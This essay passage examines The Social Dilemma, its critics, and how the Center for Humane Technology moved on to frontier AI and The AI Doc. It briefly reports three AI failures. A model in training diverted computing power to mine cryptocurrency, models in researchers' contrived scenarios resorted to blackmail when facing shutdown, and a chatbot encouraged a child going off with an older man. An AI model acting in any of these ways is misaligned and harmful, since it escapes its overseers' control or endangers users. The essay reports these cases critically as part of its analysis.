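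The film's interviewees say that recommendation software spreads false beliefs. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, says that Facebook recommended groups about "Pizzagate", a false story about child trafficking at a pizza restaurant, to people who had never searched for it. A man with a gun eventually went to the restaurant to free children he believed were held there. Chaslot says YouTube's software finds the "rabbit hole" nearest to a viewer's interests and recommends it repeatedly. O'Neil doubts that AI will fix this, because Google has no "proxy for truth that's better than a click".

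The Social Dilemma argues that social media divides people because each user sees a different feed, and two people who have never seen the same facts will each think the other is stupid. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, calls the result "2.7 billion Truman Shows", after the film about a man whose whole town is a television set.

Raskin gives the most careful account of how such small influences could add up. He says the platforms "tilt the floor" of human behaviour, so that anyone can still walk uphill but fewer people do. A change to a feed that altered the behaviour of only one user in a thousand would still affect 2.7 million people out of 2.7 billion. Showing that most users are fine therefore doesn't refute the argument. But small good effects would add up in the same way, and only evidence can show whether the overall effect is good or bad.

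### Ben and the three men

Orlowski could film glaciers shrinking for *Chasing Ice*, but he needed another way to show predictions, which a camera can't record. "How do you reveal the invisible?" he asked in Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*. He hoped that viewers would look at their phones afterwards and wonder who or what was "pulling the levers". The FAQ on the film's website gives the aim as "We wanted to bring the algorithms to life". Filming a family also helped with the problem of scale. In TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*, Vickie Curtis, one of the writers, says that you can't point a camera at all of humanity to show what is at stake.

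The story starts at dinner, when Ben's mother locks everyone's phones in a plastic container with a timer. His younger sister Isla smashes it open to reach hers and breaks Ben's screen. His mother promises to pay for a new screen if he can go a week without his phone. The container is a real product called the Kitchen Safe. Orlowski told The Moveable Fest, in *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, that once the team learned Kendall had used one on himself, they had to work it into the script.

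In the control room, three versions of the same man, one for each of Harris's goals, notice that Ben has gone. They stand over a digital figure of him, which represents the model a platform builds from a user's data. They compare him with 13,694 similar people in his area and calculate a 92.3 per cent chance that news of his ex-girlfriend and her new companion will bring him back. He returns, and to keep him there they feed him videos from a movement called the Extreme Center, which has a 62.3 per cent chance of "long-term engagement".

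Ben skips football practice to watch and barely looks up when a girl he likes invites him for a snack. The three men auction his attention to a weapons manufacturer for 4.35 cents and start promoting rallies near his home. He goes to one, and his older sister Cassandra, who has no mobile phone and reads Zuboff, goes to find him. The police put both of them on the ground.

The best moment in the drama comes just after Ben returns to his phone, when one of the three men who personify the algorithm asks the others if they ever wonder whether the feed is good for him. They say no. The exchange neatly dramatises a ranking formula with no term for the user's welfare, but it also misleads, because the men chose not to care about Ben and a formula can't make that choice. In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, objects to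 giving the algorithm human form, since the film's experts keep explaining that the harm requires no ill intent.

The percentages are invented too. Ben's story shows how a feed could lead someone to a rally, but not how many people this has happened to. Orlowski includes a real case of violence in Myanmar, where Cynthia Wong, formerly of Human Rights Watch, says the military used Facebook to help incite killings and the expulsion of 700,000 Rohingya Muslims. But the military intended to cause harm, so the film needs separate evidence for the kind of harm in Ben's story, which comes from software designed only to keep him watching.

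### Human weaknesses and existential threat

Harris, like Broussard in *Coded Bias*, begins by dismissing the Terminator. Broussard does this to reassure viewers that a robot takeover is imaginary, while Harris tells them that a different kind of takeover has already happened. He says people picture killer robots and miss that "AI already runs today's world right now".

Harris explains this in a talk near the middle of the film. He says everyone was waiting for technology to overtake human strengths, by taking people's jobs or becoming smarter than they are. But there is a "much earlier moment", he says in Scraps from the Loft's transcript, when it "exceeds and overwhelms human weaknesses". A slot machine, for example, isn't intelligent, but it can still empty a gambler's account. If Harris is right, people who wait for superintelligence before they worry are overlooking an earlier danger.

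The idea is good, but the word "moment" makes it sound more exact than it is. Casinos and propagandists exploited human weaknesses long before recommender systems existed, and the same feed can overwhelm one user and bore another. Harris gives no test for telling when society as a whole has crossed the line. He then calls the crossing "checkmate on humanity", which implies that nothing can be done. Raicu quotes a later interview in which Harris explained that the checkmate line had followed a different part of his talk, about deepfakes (fake recordings made with AI). The film's editing therefore made a remark about deepfakes appear to be about feeds.

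When Harris first told Orlowski that social media was an existential threat, Orlowski's reaction was "what the hell are you talking about?" In the film, Harris admits that it is "a big claim" and that nobody scrolling through a phone can see the threat. He argues that the danger is the technology's ability to bring out the worst in people, with "the worst in society being the existential threat". He lists outrage, loneliness, distrust and election hacking, and imagines a society so caught up in them that it can no longer repair itself. Kendall's greatest fear for the near future is civil war. Lanier thinks that another 20 years on the present course would probably ruin democracies and the world economy, and that humanity probably wouldn't survive.

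Only Lanier's last claim plainly describes an existential risk in the AI safety researchers' sense. Countries have recovered from civil wars. Harris came closer to connecting feeds with existential risk when he told Wiblin that societies must agree on what to do about nuclear weapons, climate change and AI safety, and that time is running out. In this version, feeds do harm indirectly, by making every other danger harder to deal with. The connection is plausible, but it depends on three claims that each need support: that feeds seriously reduce agreement, that governments would otherwise have acted in time, and that their failure would be irreversible. Orlowski's interviewees mostly assert the first claim without supporting it and assume the other two.

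*The Social Dilemma* blames feeds built to hold attention for both present harm and possible catastrophe. It starts with a girl crying over a comment about her looks and goes on to warn of the end of civilisation. *Coded Bias* covers only people whom a system has already harmed. Orlowski's interviewees fear that an existing system will go on doing what it does now, whereas AI safety researchers mostly fear systems more capable than today's.

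### A machine with the wrong goal

Seibert describes machine learning in terms that safety researchers would accept. Engineers give computers "the goal state", the computers learn how to reach it, and "no one really understands what they're doing" to get there. O'Neil adds that someone has to define success first, and that companies usually define it as profit. Facebook's 2018 change fits this description well. The company wanted meaningful conversation, measured it by comments because it could count them, and got quarrels instead. This resembles reward hacking, except that publishers found the loophole and the software only spread what they wrote.

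The likeness is limited because Facebook's feed did more or less what Zuckerberg wanted, whereas in the usual AI safety problem a system fails to do what its own designers want. In April 2020 his staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he replied that he was open to testing the idea, but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interaction. He knew about the side effects and kept the goal. Orlowski told The Almanac in 2020 that "the business model is misaligned with society", which correctly identifies the conflict as one between the company and the public. Better methods of making AI obey its owner would not have helped Ben, and might have made his feed more effective.

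Safety researchers worry about a system capable enough to prevent people from correcting it, which a feed can't do. Resistance to shutting down a feed would come from the company's investors rather than its software. Alex Roetter, once Twitter's head of engineering, says that a company could shut down its service, but that doing so would destroy perhaps $20 billion of shareholder value and bring lawsuits.

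The interviewees differ on how much control people still have over the technology. Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, says the algorithm has "a mind of its own", and Sandy Parakilas, formerly of Facebook, says that people have "almost lost control over these systems". Rosenstein's account is the only one of the three that leaves a role for legislators. He says that the way the technology works "is not a law of physics", because people like him made the choices and people can change them.

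### What the filmmakers want done

Most of the film's proposals concern money. Lanier says any solution has to realign the financial incentives. Joe Toscano, who used to work at Google, suggests taxing companies on the data they hold, much as a household pays for the water it uses. Parakilas wants privacy laws like those that bind phone companies. Zuboff goes furthest, proposing to outlaw the trade in predictions about people, as countries outlaw the trade in human organs.

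These would affect the feed in the invented example in quite different ways. A data tax or a privacy law might make the predictions less accurate, but the company could still award 15 points for a comment. Zuboff's ban would remove much of the reason for collecting the comments. None of the speakers works through such differences on screen, and Wiblin thought the film left out solutions almost entirely.

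In their interview, Harris suggested that Congress could ban large platforms from targeting advertising by behaviour and require them to charge subscriptions once they passed a certain size. Because some people could not pay, governments might treat a basic version as an essential service and subsidise it. This directly targets the incentive to hold attention, but may not remove it. A subscriber who hardly opens an app is likely to cancel, so the company would still want people to use it habitually, though less intensely. In his notes to the episode, Wiblin raises another difficulty, that politicians would have their own reasons for wanting influence over how people communicate.

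Over the closing credits, the interviewees advise viewers to turn off notifications, check a claim before sharing it and never accept a video that YouTube recommends. Haidt gives parents three rules: no devices in the bedroom after a fixed time, no social media before high school (he would prefer 16), and a daily time limit agreed with the child. The film recommends deleting accounts only in these credits, where Lanier tells viewers to "get out of the system". He doesn't expect most people to follow him, but he wants enough of them to leave that a society can discuss the platforms outside them. Loeb wrongly complains in a long review, *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, that the film never recommends deleting an account.

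The makers concede in their FAQ that deleting an account "won't solve the systemic problem", partly because people who stay off social media still live among those who use it. Harris told Wiblin that expecting users to install their own protections was like building a nuclear power plant in a town and telling the residents to buy hazmat suits. Orlowski thought the fastest remedy was to change how engineers build the products, and he hoped some engineers would refuse to keep building them the same way.

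## How people around The Social Dilemma came to campaign on frontier AI

When Tristan Harris worked at Google in 2013, he knew that the London company DeepMind had software learning to play Atari games. But he said in Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* that he did not take the risks of artificial general intelligence seriously at the time and thought of it as "something more mystical". He worried more about social media, because it already looked to him like a runaway AI. By 2026 he was warning of an "anti-human future", and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), which he co-founded with Aza Raskin, was publishing plans for governing AI.

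Raskin came to AI as an enthusiast. Since 2017 he has worked on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. In early 2022, when perhaps a hundred people were using the new image generators, he tried to explain them to reporters, who seemed to follow but then asked which database the pictures had come from. People in the AI industry were also asking him and Harris for help. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris compares these requests to a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944, warning that the Manhattan Project was about to change the world and that nobody was handling it safely.

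On 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the two men gave a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. CHT published the talk as *The A.I. Dilemma*. They argued that a few companies were pushing language models into public use faster than anyone could check them, and they asked for releases to slow down but not for research to end. They also said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from failure to control AI. That figure came from a survey that most of the invited researchers had not answered.

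### Feeds as a first, simple AI

Harris and Raskin see competition as the link between social media feeds and frontier AI. They say a new technology creates duties not yet written into law. If it also gives power to whoever has it, they argue, companies will race for it, and the race will end badly unless they agree on limits.

In this account, social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI. The software only chose which post or video to show next, but companies competing for attention released it to billions of people before anyone understood its effects. By the time the public understood them, teenagers' friendships, newsrooms and election campaigns depended on the platforms, so the platforms were very hard to regulate. Raskin calls this software "curation AI" and the newer models "creation AI", because they write, draw and program. He and Harris wanted rules for the new models before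 society came to depend on them too.

An invented example shows how the race works. Two AI companies, A and B, can each spend six months testing a new model or release it now. The table gives the value of each outcome to each company, with A's first.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A does better by releasing (4 against 3), and if B releases, A still does better by releasing (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Neither can fix this alone, which is why Harris and Raskin ask for agreements and laws instead of only appealing to executives' consciences. The same table would describe two video sites deciding whether to play the next clip automatically.

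In a 2023 television interview with Lester Holt, transcribed on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Video Link*, Harris said that the launch of ChatGPT was "like firing the starting gun", because other companies thought they would lose to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, if they held back. Soon afterwards, Snapchat added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its app, which many teenagers use. Raskin tested the chatbot by posing as a child about to go away with a man 18 years older, and its replies expressed delight for the child.

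The analogy fits chatbots best. CHT says that companies once raced for attention and now race for intimacy, because users will keep the chatbot they confide in. The commercial pressure differs somewhat, since many chatbot users pay for subscriptions, and the makers of *The Social Dilemma* excused Netflix because it had that business model. CHT answers that users who grow dependent on a chatbot keep talking to it and supply the company with data.

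AI has also spread quickly, as social media did. By the estimates Harris and Raskin used, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. The comparison is weaker on regulation than it was in 2023, because the European Union now places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, which is more than any government asked of Facebook in its first years.

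Others from the technology industry have drawn the same comparison. In September 2026 the founder of Google's trust and safety team called for slower AI development and said the industry was repeating its social media mistakes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More than Social Media* (2026).

### Where the analogy breaks down

A feed and a language model go wrong in different ways. If angry comments push a post to the top of a feed, an engineer can find the weight given to those comments and lower it. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. No engineer chose a weight for flattery or deceit, so engineers can't reduce either by lowering one.

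The conflict of interest also differs. Facebook's feed served Facebook at the public's expense, but Harris now also warns about models that do what their makers don't want. He told Den of Geek that engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba had found a model in training diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. He also cites models that resort to blackmail when told they face shutdown. The best-known blackmail results came from fictional scenarios that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, so they show that a model can do this but not how often it would. Neither example has a counterpart in *The Social Dilemma*.

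The harms would also reach people differently. If the film is right, feeds do a little damage to very many users, and researchers can look for it in surveys and hospital records. The catastrophes Harris and Raskin fear might need only one person who makes a weapon with a model's help, or one system its developers could not stop. Nobody can measure those in advance the way researchers can measure teenage depression. They could also be harder to undo. Facebook can change its feed overnight, but when somebody leaked its language model in 2023, a few days after the company had offered it to researchers, Facebook could not recall the copies.

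AI companies also differ from feed companies in that a catastrophe would harm the executives who caused it as well as the public, whereas a feed's harm falls on its users. Suppose that A itself loses 2 points on average by releasing an untested model, because of the risk of disaster. If B tests, A now gets 3 by testing and only 2 by releasing, so it tests. But if A is convinced that B will release and cause the same disaster anyway, A loses the 2 points whatever it does. It then gets −1 by testing and 0 by releasing, so it releases. Fear of catastrophe may therefore not stop a race unless the companies trust each other. This is why frontier AI needs some way for rivals to check on one another, which was never much of an issue for feeds.

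Raskin has since added a reason for rivals to hurry that didn't apply to social media, where a better feed gained a platform users but didn't design the next feed. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he says that AI able to automate programming could help build better AI, so whoever developed it first might move further and further ahead of everyone else.

This difference also exposes a weakness in the two men's 2023 call for slower public release. Slower release is a sensible answer to social media, which hurts people only once they use it, but a poor answer to a model that could be stolen or escape control while still inside the laboratory. They said then that the "AGI apocalypse" was a real concern but not the subject of their talk. As they have taken it up, they have had to ask for more than slower release.

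The analogy also assumes that humanity "lost" its first contact with AI. Researchers still dispute how much harm feeds have done. If they have done less than Harris believes, he would lose his main example of a race ending badly, but the logic in the table would still hold.

### How The AI Doc came about

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It owes a good deal to *The Social Dilemma*. One of its producers is Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once* and whose concern about technology grew urgent after he saw Orlowski's film. He told Den of Geek that he came to think of social media as "the baby AI", which "funneled" him into asking what AI itself would do.

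The producer Jonathan Wang had listened to hundreds of hours of CHT's podcast during the pandemic. In CHT's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, he recalls that he contacted Raskin while *Everything Everywhere* was in cinemas, and that he and Kwan then met Raskin and Harris in San Francisco. People in Hollywood often arrange such meetings with people they admire, and nobody had a film in mind. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Harris and Raskin asked the filmmakers how much they knew about language models. Kwan and Wang decided to make something, but didn't know whether it would be a documentary or a drama. Kwan sent the 2023 talk to Ted Tremper, a producer who had worked on *The Daily Show*, and Tremper joined them.

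CHT helped prompt a film in which both its founders appear. Raskin says they had been calling since the talk for an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war that more than 100 million Americans watched. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He signed a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals in 1987, but by then four years had passed and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Harris concedes that the film was no "magic bullet". In SHOOT's *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), Harris, who has no financial stake in *The AI Doc*, said he hoped it would be "'The Social Dilemma' for AI".

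The filmmakers went well beyond CHT's circle. Roher had made *Navalny*, and his team and Kwan's began discussing a collaboration while both were campaigning for Oscars. Three weeks after the 2023 ceremony, where both teams' films won, Tremper emailed more than 80 leading figures in AI and got six replies. Those six helped him reach others, and eventually the heads of the companies. The team filmed more than 40 interviews, after preliminary conversations with about 140 people, according to Sundance Institute's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. They had hoped to finish within a year but took almost three.

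Roher appears in the film as an anxious man about to become a father. In *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, Bui traces the idea for the film to the moment Roher learned that his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, was pregnant. The team wanted a film that would not date within weeks, so it focused on how the technology works and what drives the people building it, and used drawings and stop-motion animation instead of the usual digital effects.

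### Who speaks, and when

Roher begins with people who think AI could kill everyone, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jeffrey Ladish. Ladish explains that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, and that such a machine could treat humans the way road builders treat an anthill. Roher tells Lindy what he has heard, and Lindy tells him to find some hope. He finds it among the optimists, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who points out that technology has made life better before.

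*The AI Doc* turns to present harm after extinction and hope. In *Movie Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI and existential risk, says this part features Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, her co-author on the language model paper, alongside worries about deepfakes, inequality, electricity and water. Engadget's writer, in *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, says Gebru appears only briefly and wishes there were more of her. Deborah Raji is also listed as an interviewee. When Tremper described the film's order on CHT's podcast, he went from extinction to hope to "tremendously difficult questions" and did not mention present harm as a separate stage.

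The film then turns to the race between companies. Harris says that letting everyone build whatever they like would end in disaster, while shutting AI down would give up its benefits and require China's agreement. He wants a narrow path between the two. Roher uses the same phrase for his own view in interviews, so Harris, a founder of CHT, supplied much of the film's conclusion as well as some of its inspiration.

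Finally, Roher questions Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Tremper says that Roher "gets no reassurances" from them. Elon Musk agreed to take part but never did, and Mark Zuckerberg declined. The film ends by urging viewers to press politicians for action, including international agreement.

### How the two camps received it

AI safety writers mostly loved the film. Mowshowitz calls it "a brilliant piece of work" and reports that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, highly recommended it. Some of the people Bensinger disagrees with most also praised it, including Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon, who appears in the film, found it fairly balanced. Mowshowitz also complained that the optimists offered good feelings instead of arguments,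 and that the film never justified its claim that the least careful company wins. He minded the section on present harms less, writing that he would "allow" it because "you do have to cover your bases".

AI ethics writers objected to roughly this. Bender had agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to help viewers make sense of the debate. But in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film a "vehicle for hype" that moves between people predicting doom and people predicting paradise, and rarely checks what either group says. One speaker claims, unchallenged, that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. They much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, in which Bender also appears. Alix Dunn, who hosts the podcast Computer Says Maybe, said she felt she had watched "industry propaganda". She was particularly bothered that the AI companies'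 press offices had liked the filmmakers' approach enough to make their chief executives available.

Her point about access is fair. Kwan has said that executives have no incentive to appear in documentaries without some control over the message, and that he wanted the film even-handed enough to include them. Mowshowitz, who admired the interviews, also says that Roher didn't grill anyone. But "propaganda" is hard to reconcile with a film that opens with the argument of people who want the industry stopped. The complaint about order seems stronger to anyone who has seen *Coded Bias*. Kantayya began with a woman whose face a machine could not detect, then let experts explain why. Roher began with warnings about the end of the world, and by the time he reached people whom AI had already hurt, they seemed like one more item on a list. In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Tallerico, who belongs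 to neither camp and liked the film, also wanted more about class, wealth and software that makes fake nude pictures of real people.

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas, though Harris had told SHOOT that he wanted it to start a movement "the size of humanity". The Numbers lists takings of $646,020 from 786 American cinemas on the opening weekend and $1,271,825 after two weeks. At roughly $12 a ticket, that is a little over 100,000 people in total, and about 70 per cinema on the opening weekend. The film's home release on 14 April will have added viewers.

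### What the other interviewees did

Among the people in *The Social Dilemma*, it was mainly those at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) who moved from social media feeds to frontier AI. Orlowski-Yang, the film's director, returned to the glaciers of his first film with *Chasing Time* (2024) and did not direct *The AI Doc*.

Several of his interviewees have spoken about AI without adopting Harris's view of it. Jaron Lanier, who works for Microsoft, argued in the *New Yorker* in April 2023 that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature, because a language model blends things that people have made. He wants companies to trace and pay those people, an idea he calls "data dignity". Roger McNamee complained in *Time* that same month that companies were releasing generative AI to the public before showing that it was safe. His position is close to what Harris and Raskin were asking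 for, but it doesn't depend on a fear of superintelligence.

Shoshana Zuboff has kept working on surveillance capitalism, and in a 2022 paper she again argued for abolishing the trade in personal data. Justin Rosenstein founded One Project, a non-profit that works on more democratic ways of running economies and governments. In 2023, Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt wrote that AI would make social media more toxic. Haidt then published a bestseller about phones and childhood. Cathy O'Neil runs a company that audits algorithms, much as she recommended in both films.

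### What CHT wants now

CHT's 2026 programme covers far more than catastrophe. Its *AI Legislative Guide*, written for American politicians, proposes defining AI as a product in law, so that people it injures can sue its maker as they could the maker of a faulty car. Developers would owe a duty of care to customers and the public. The guide also calls for independent audits, mandatory testing before release and protection for employees who report dangers. It recommends limits on children's use of chatbots that act like human friends. Companies would get tax breaks for keeping and training workers, and would bear some of the cost when AI replaces workers.

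Much of this could have come from *Coded Bias*. Mandatory testing resembles O'Neil's "FDA for algorithms", and Harris and Raskin made the same comparison with medicines in 2023. The child protection measures come directly from *The Social Dilemma*.

Liability works better for some of these dangers than for others. The guide names Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. A court can hear a claim from a bereaved family, and the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful. That prospect adds little deterrence when a disaster would bankrupt the company many times over, and none when it would leave nobody to sue. Those dangers call for rules that apply beforehand. CHT's *The AI Roadmap* includes internationally agreed limits among its seven principles, partly to prevent AI that operates "beyond human control".

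CHT has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaign on existential risk, and labour organisations such as the American Federation of Teachers. According to daily.dev's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, the declaration calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists have shown it is safe, and for bans on AI designed to improve or copy itself. In 2023 Harris and Raskin insisted they were not trying to stop research, but a ban on self-improving AI would stop some of it.

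Harris was still describing the problem as a race in September 2026, when TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) reported his view that egos were also driving it. He thinks governments can agree on limits because neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump would want to lose control to a machine. That is a better reason for hope than any he could offer about social media feeds, because heads of state never feared losing control to Instagram.

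## Critics who say the films exaggerate or blame the wrong cause

Most of the published criticism concerns *The Social Dilemma*. Facebook objected to it, and so did free-market economists, technology bloggers, and left-wing scholars who thought it far too gentle on the industry. These critics disagree with each other almost as much as with Orlowski, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

### Facebook's seven points

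Facebook replied in October 2020, the month after the Netflix release, with *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong*. Its seven headings are addiction, advertising, algorithms, data, polarisation, elections and misinformation. The company first complains that Orlowski included no current platform employees and no experts who disagreed with him, ignored what the companies had already fixed, and relied on people who had left years before.

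Facebook is nearly right that The Social Dilemma leaves out dissent, but David Henderson, an economist writing for the Hoover Institution, spotted one exception. In footage of a panel discussion, a man tells Harris that newspapers and television also played on people's weaknesses, and that social media is just the next thing. Henderson recognised him as Kevin Murphy, a celebrated University of Chicago economist, but had to pause and rewind to find the name card. Orlowski gives the credentials of the interviewees who criticise social media, but not Murphy's.

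Including the missing employees might not have helped Facebook much. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. Gizmodo describes the documents as an "unfiltered, if fragmented" look at the company, and her lawyers selected from them for the complaints. Both are better for checking particular claims than for judging Facebook as a whole.

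Facebook claims that its News Feed teams have no incentive to increase the time people spend on the platform. As evidence, it cites its 2018 ranking change, which it says cut use by 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of the roughly 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily. But the company was worried about a fall in comments and other responses, and Metz reported for CNN that it rushed out the new system in response. A team can ignore time spent and still build for engagement. Facebook's own researchers later warned that the change was making the feed "an angrier place", according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2021).

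Facebook wrote in its rebuttal that it had removed over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, and had found more than 94 per cent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much stayed up. Silicon Republic's *8 SEC complaints filed by Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021) reports that one complaint cites internal documents that put deletions at under 5 per cent of the hate speech people posted. If the share was exactly 5 per cent that quarter, users would have posted 440 million pieces. Facebook would have found about 21 million of the 22 million it removed before anyone reported them, but 418 million would have stayed on the site. Facebook replies that the measure that matters is how often people see hate speech. That is reasonable, since a post that nobody sees does little harm, but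 the rebuttal used a different measure.

Facebook also said it took steps to reduce polarising content. Its researchers had tested its recommendations using accounts that followed Donald Trump, Melania Trump and Fox News. The software recommended polarising content to these accounts after one day and conspiracy pages after two, according to Newser. The test shows what Facebook offered a new conservative user, but not how many real users followed the recommendations. CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* reports Haugen's allegation that Facebook withdrew some of its election safeguards after the November 2020 vote. Even if the October rebuttal described those safeguards accurately, it could still give readers too much confidence in them.

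Some of Facebook's points are valid. It denies selling users' personal information, but Raskin says much the same in The Social Dilemma. It also says that most of what people see comes from friends and family and isn't political. That is a fair correction to the film's drama, in which a political movement takes over a boy's feed within days.

### Criti-hype

Orlowski's interviewees describe software that can predict people and change what they believe. Companies that sell advertising would like their customers to believe this too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' exaggerated claims about a technology's power. In his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he complains that such critics repeat the promoters' claims of extraordinary change and simply present the change as harmful. If he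 is right, a film like Orlowski's gives the platforms free publicity and leaves viewers afraid of a power that the platforms may not have.

Zuboff's claim that the companies sell certainty is the easiest to dispute. Antonio García Martínez, who used to work on advertising at Facebook, objected that he spent his days there building probabilistic models, which only estimate how likely something is. He also said that Facebook had copied methods direct-mail firms had used for decades. Mike Masnick quotes him approvingly in Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* and adds that most advertising on social media is still garbage. Masnick also quotes the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, who thinks platforms should not track people but calls the idea that they control you "overblown".

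Critics on both the right and the left say *The Social Dilemma* overstates how much platforms control their users. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2020) objects that the film treats nearly everyone as "helpless puppets". Social Media Collective's *More than tools* (2020) argues that users and designers together produce what happens online, so users share some responsibility for it, though the platforms' owners remain culpable.

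NetFamilyNews identifies the mistake in the reasoning most precisely when it says the film "assumes companies' intentions for their products are users' outcomes". An engineer can testify that he built a feature to keep people scrolling, but finding out whether it worked and how it affected them requires research on users. Instead of that research, Orlowski mostly gives viewers the story of two fictional siblings, Ben and Isla.

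Harris has already conceded that advertising persuades people less than its sellers pretend, and his argument about attention doesn't depend on ads being that persuasive. But he easily slips back into large claims. In *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, an interview from October 2020, Kantrowitz (2020) asked him how much responsibility users bear. Harris replied that responsibility lies with whoever has more power, and gave the example of a platform with "more than 50% influence over your actions". Nobody has measured a platform's influence in this way, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

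Vinsel's objection works against that answer and the control room's 92.3 per cent. It is weak against the documents that Haugen disclosed, because Facebook's researchers were telling their own managers that the feed had become angrier, not advertising anything.

### Whether feeds are the cause

Facebook said in its rebuttal that polarisation and populism existed long before it did. It made the same defence after the leak, according to the title of Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021). Portside, a left-wing site with no interest in defending Facebook, also says the film blames technology for problems with deeper causes, including economic inequality.

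Kantrowitz gave Harris the harder case of WhatsApp, where conspiracy theories also spread even though it has no advertisements or ranked feed. Kantrowitz suspected that the share button did more damage than the algorithm. Harris answered that WhatsApp's parent company depends on engagement, and that features such as read receipts make people feel guilty if they don't respond. His answer may explain why people keep opening WhatsApp, but not why they forward false claims.

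A better reply, from *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma*, is that the two products may spread misinformation for different reasons. False stories can spread on WhatsApp without a recommender system, but this doesn't prove that recommender systems have no effect.

When Kantrowitz pressed him on how much blame social media deserves, Harris listed other causes of loneliness, including inequality, drug addiction and the loss of public spaces. He still called social media "a dominant force" in the recent growth of conspiracy thinking. His main evidence was an internal Facebook finding that its own recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups. That finding is damning for the recommendation feature, but it can't show how much of the national rise in conspiracy thinking Facebook caused, because it doesn't include how many people joined or how many of those who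 followed a recommendation would have found a similar group anyway.

### Repentant insiders and earlier critics

Six months before *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix, Maria Farrell (2020), in *The Prodigal Tech Bro*, described executives who suddenly find their former employers toxic and are welcomed back with book deals and TED talks. The biblical prodigal son hits bottom and walks home expecting to work as a servant, but these executives return without hitting bottom first. After the film's release, Farrell (2020) wrote in *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* that it repeats their failing by putting the people who caused the problem at the centre of the conversation about fixing it. She argued that this crowds out those whom the platforms hurt or who wrecked their careers by speaking up.

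Loeb is harsher. He says the insiders are fools if they didn't foresee the harm and liars if they did, so no one should trust them to fix it. His argument overlooks that a person can honestly misjudge a product at 25 and understand it at 35. Kendall's memories of the "dials" at Facebook are also evidence, whatever one thinks of his foresight. Masnick points out, though, that Kendall now runs a company that helps people use their phones less, which gives him a reason to call phones addictive.

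Loeb is more convincing about the effect on the film's politics. People who built the platforms tend to want to keep them. Lanier says over the credits that he only wants to reform Google and Facebook, not harm them, while Loeb wants to dismantle them. Of the interviewees, Zuboff, a professor who wants to outlaw the trade the platforms depend on, comes closest to Loeb's position. Loeb also thinks Orlowski invented the "Extreme Center" to avoid saying that a boy like Ben would probably have ended up on the far right.

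Raicu defends the insiders on the grounds that they call for regulation, which contradicts what Silicon Valley used to say about itself. Harris told Kantrowitz that many researchers, especially Black researchers and women of colour, had raised the alarm long before, and that insiders could add an account of the decisions they had made. That justifies interviewing the insiders but not leaving out so many of those researchers. In his review of *The Social Dilemma*, Loeb names about a dozen critics he would rather hear from, including Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks and Meredith Broussard. All three are in *Coded Bias*, which had premiered at the same festival.

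### A manipulative film about manipulation

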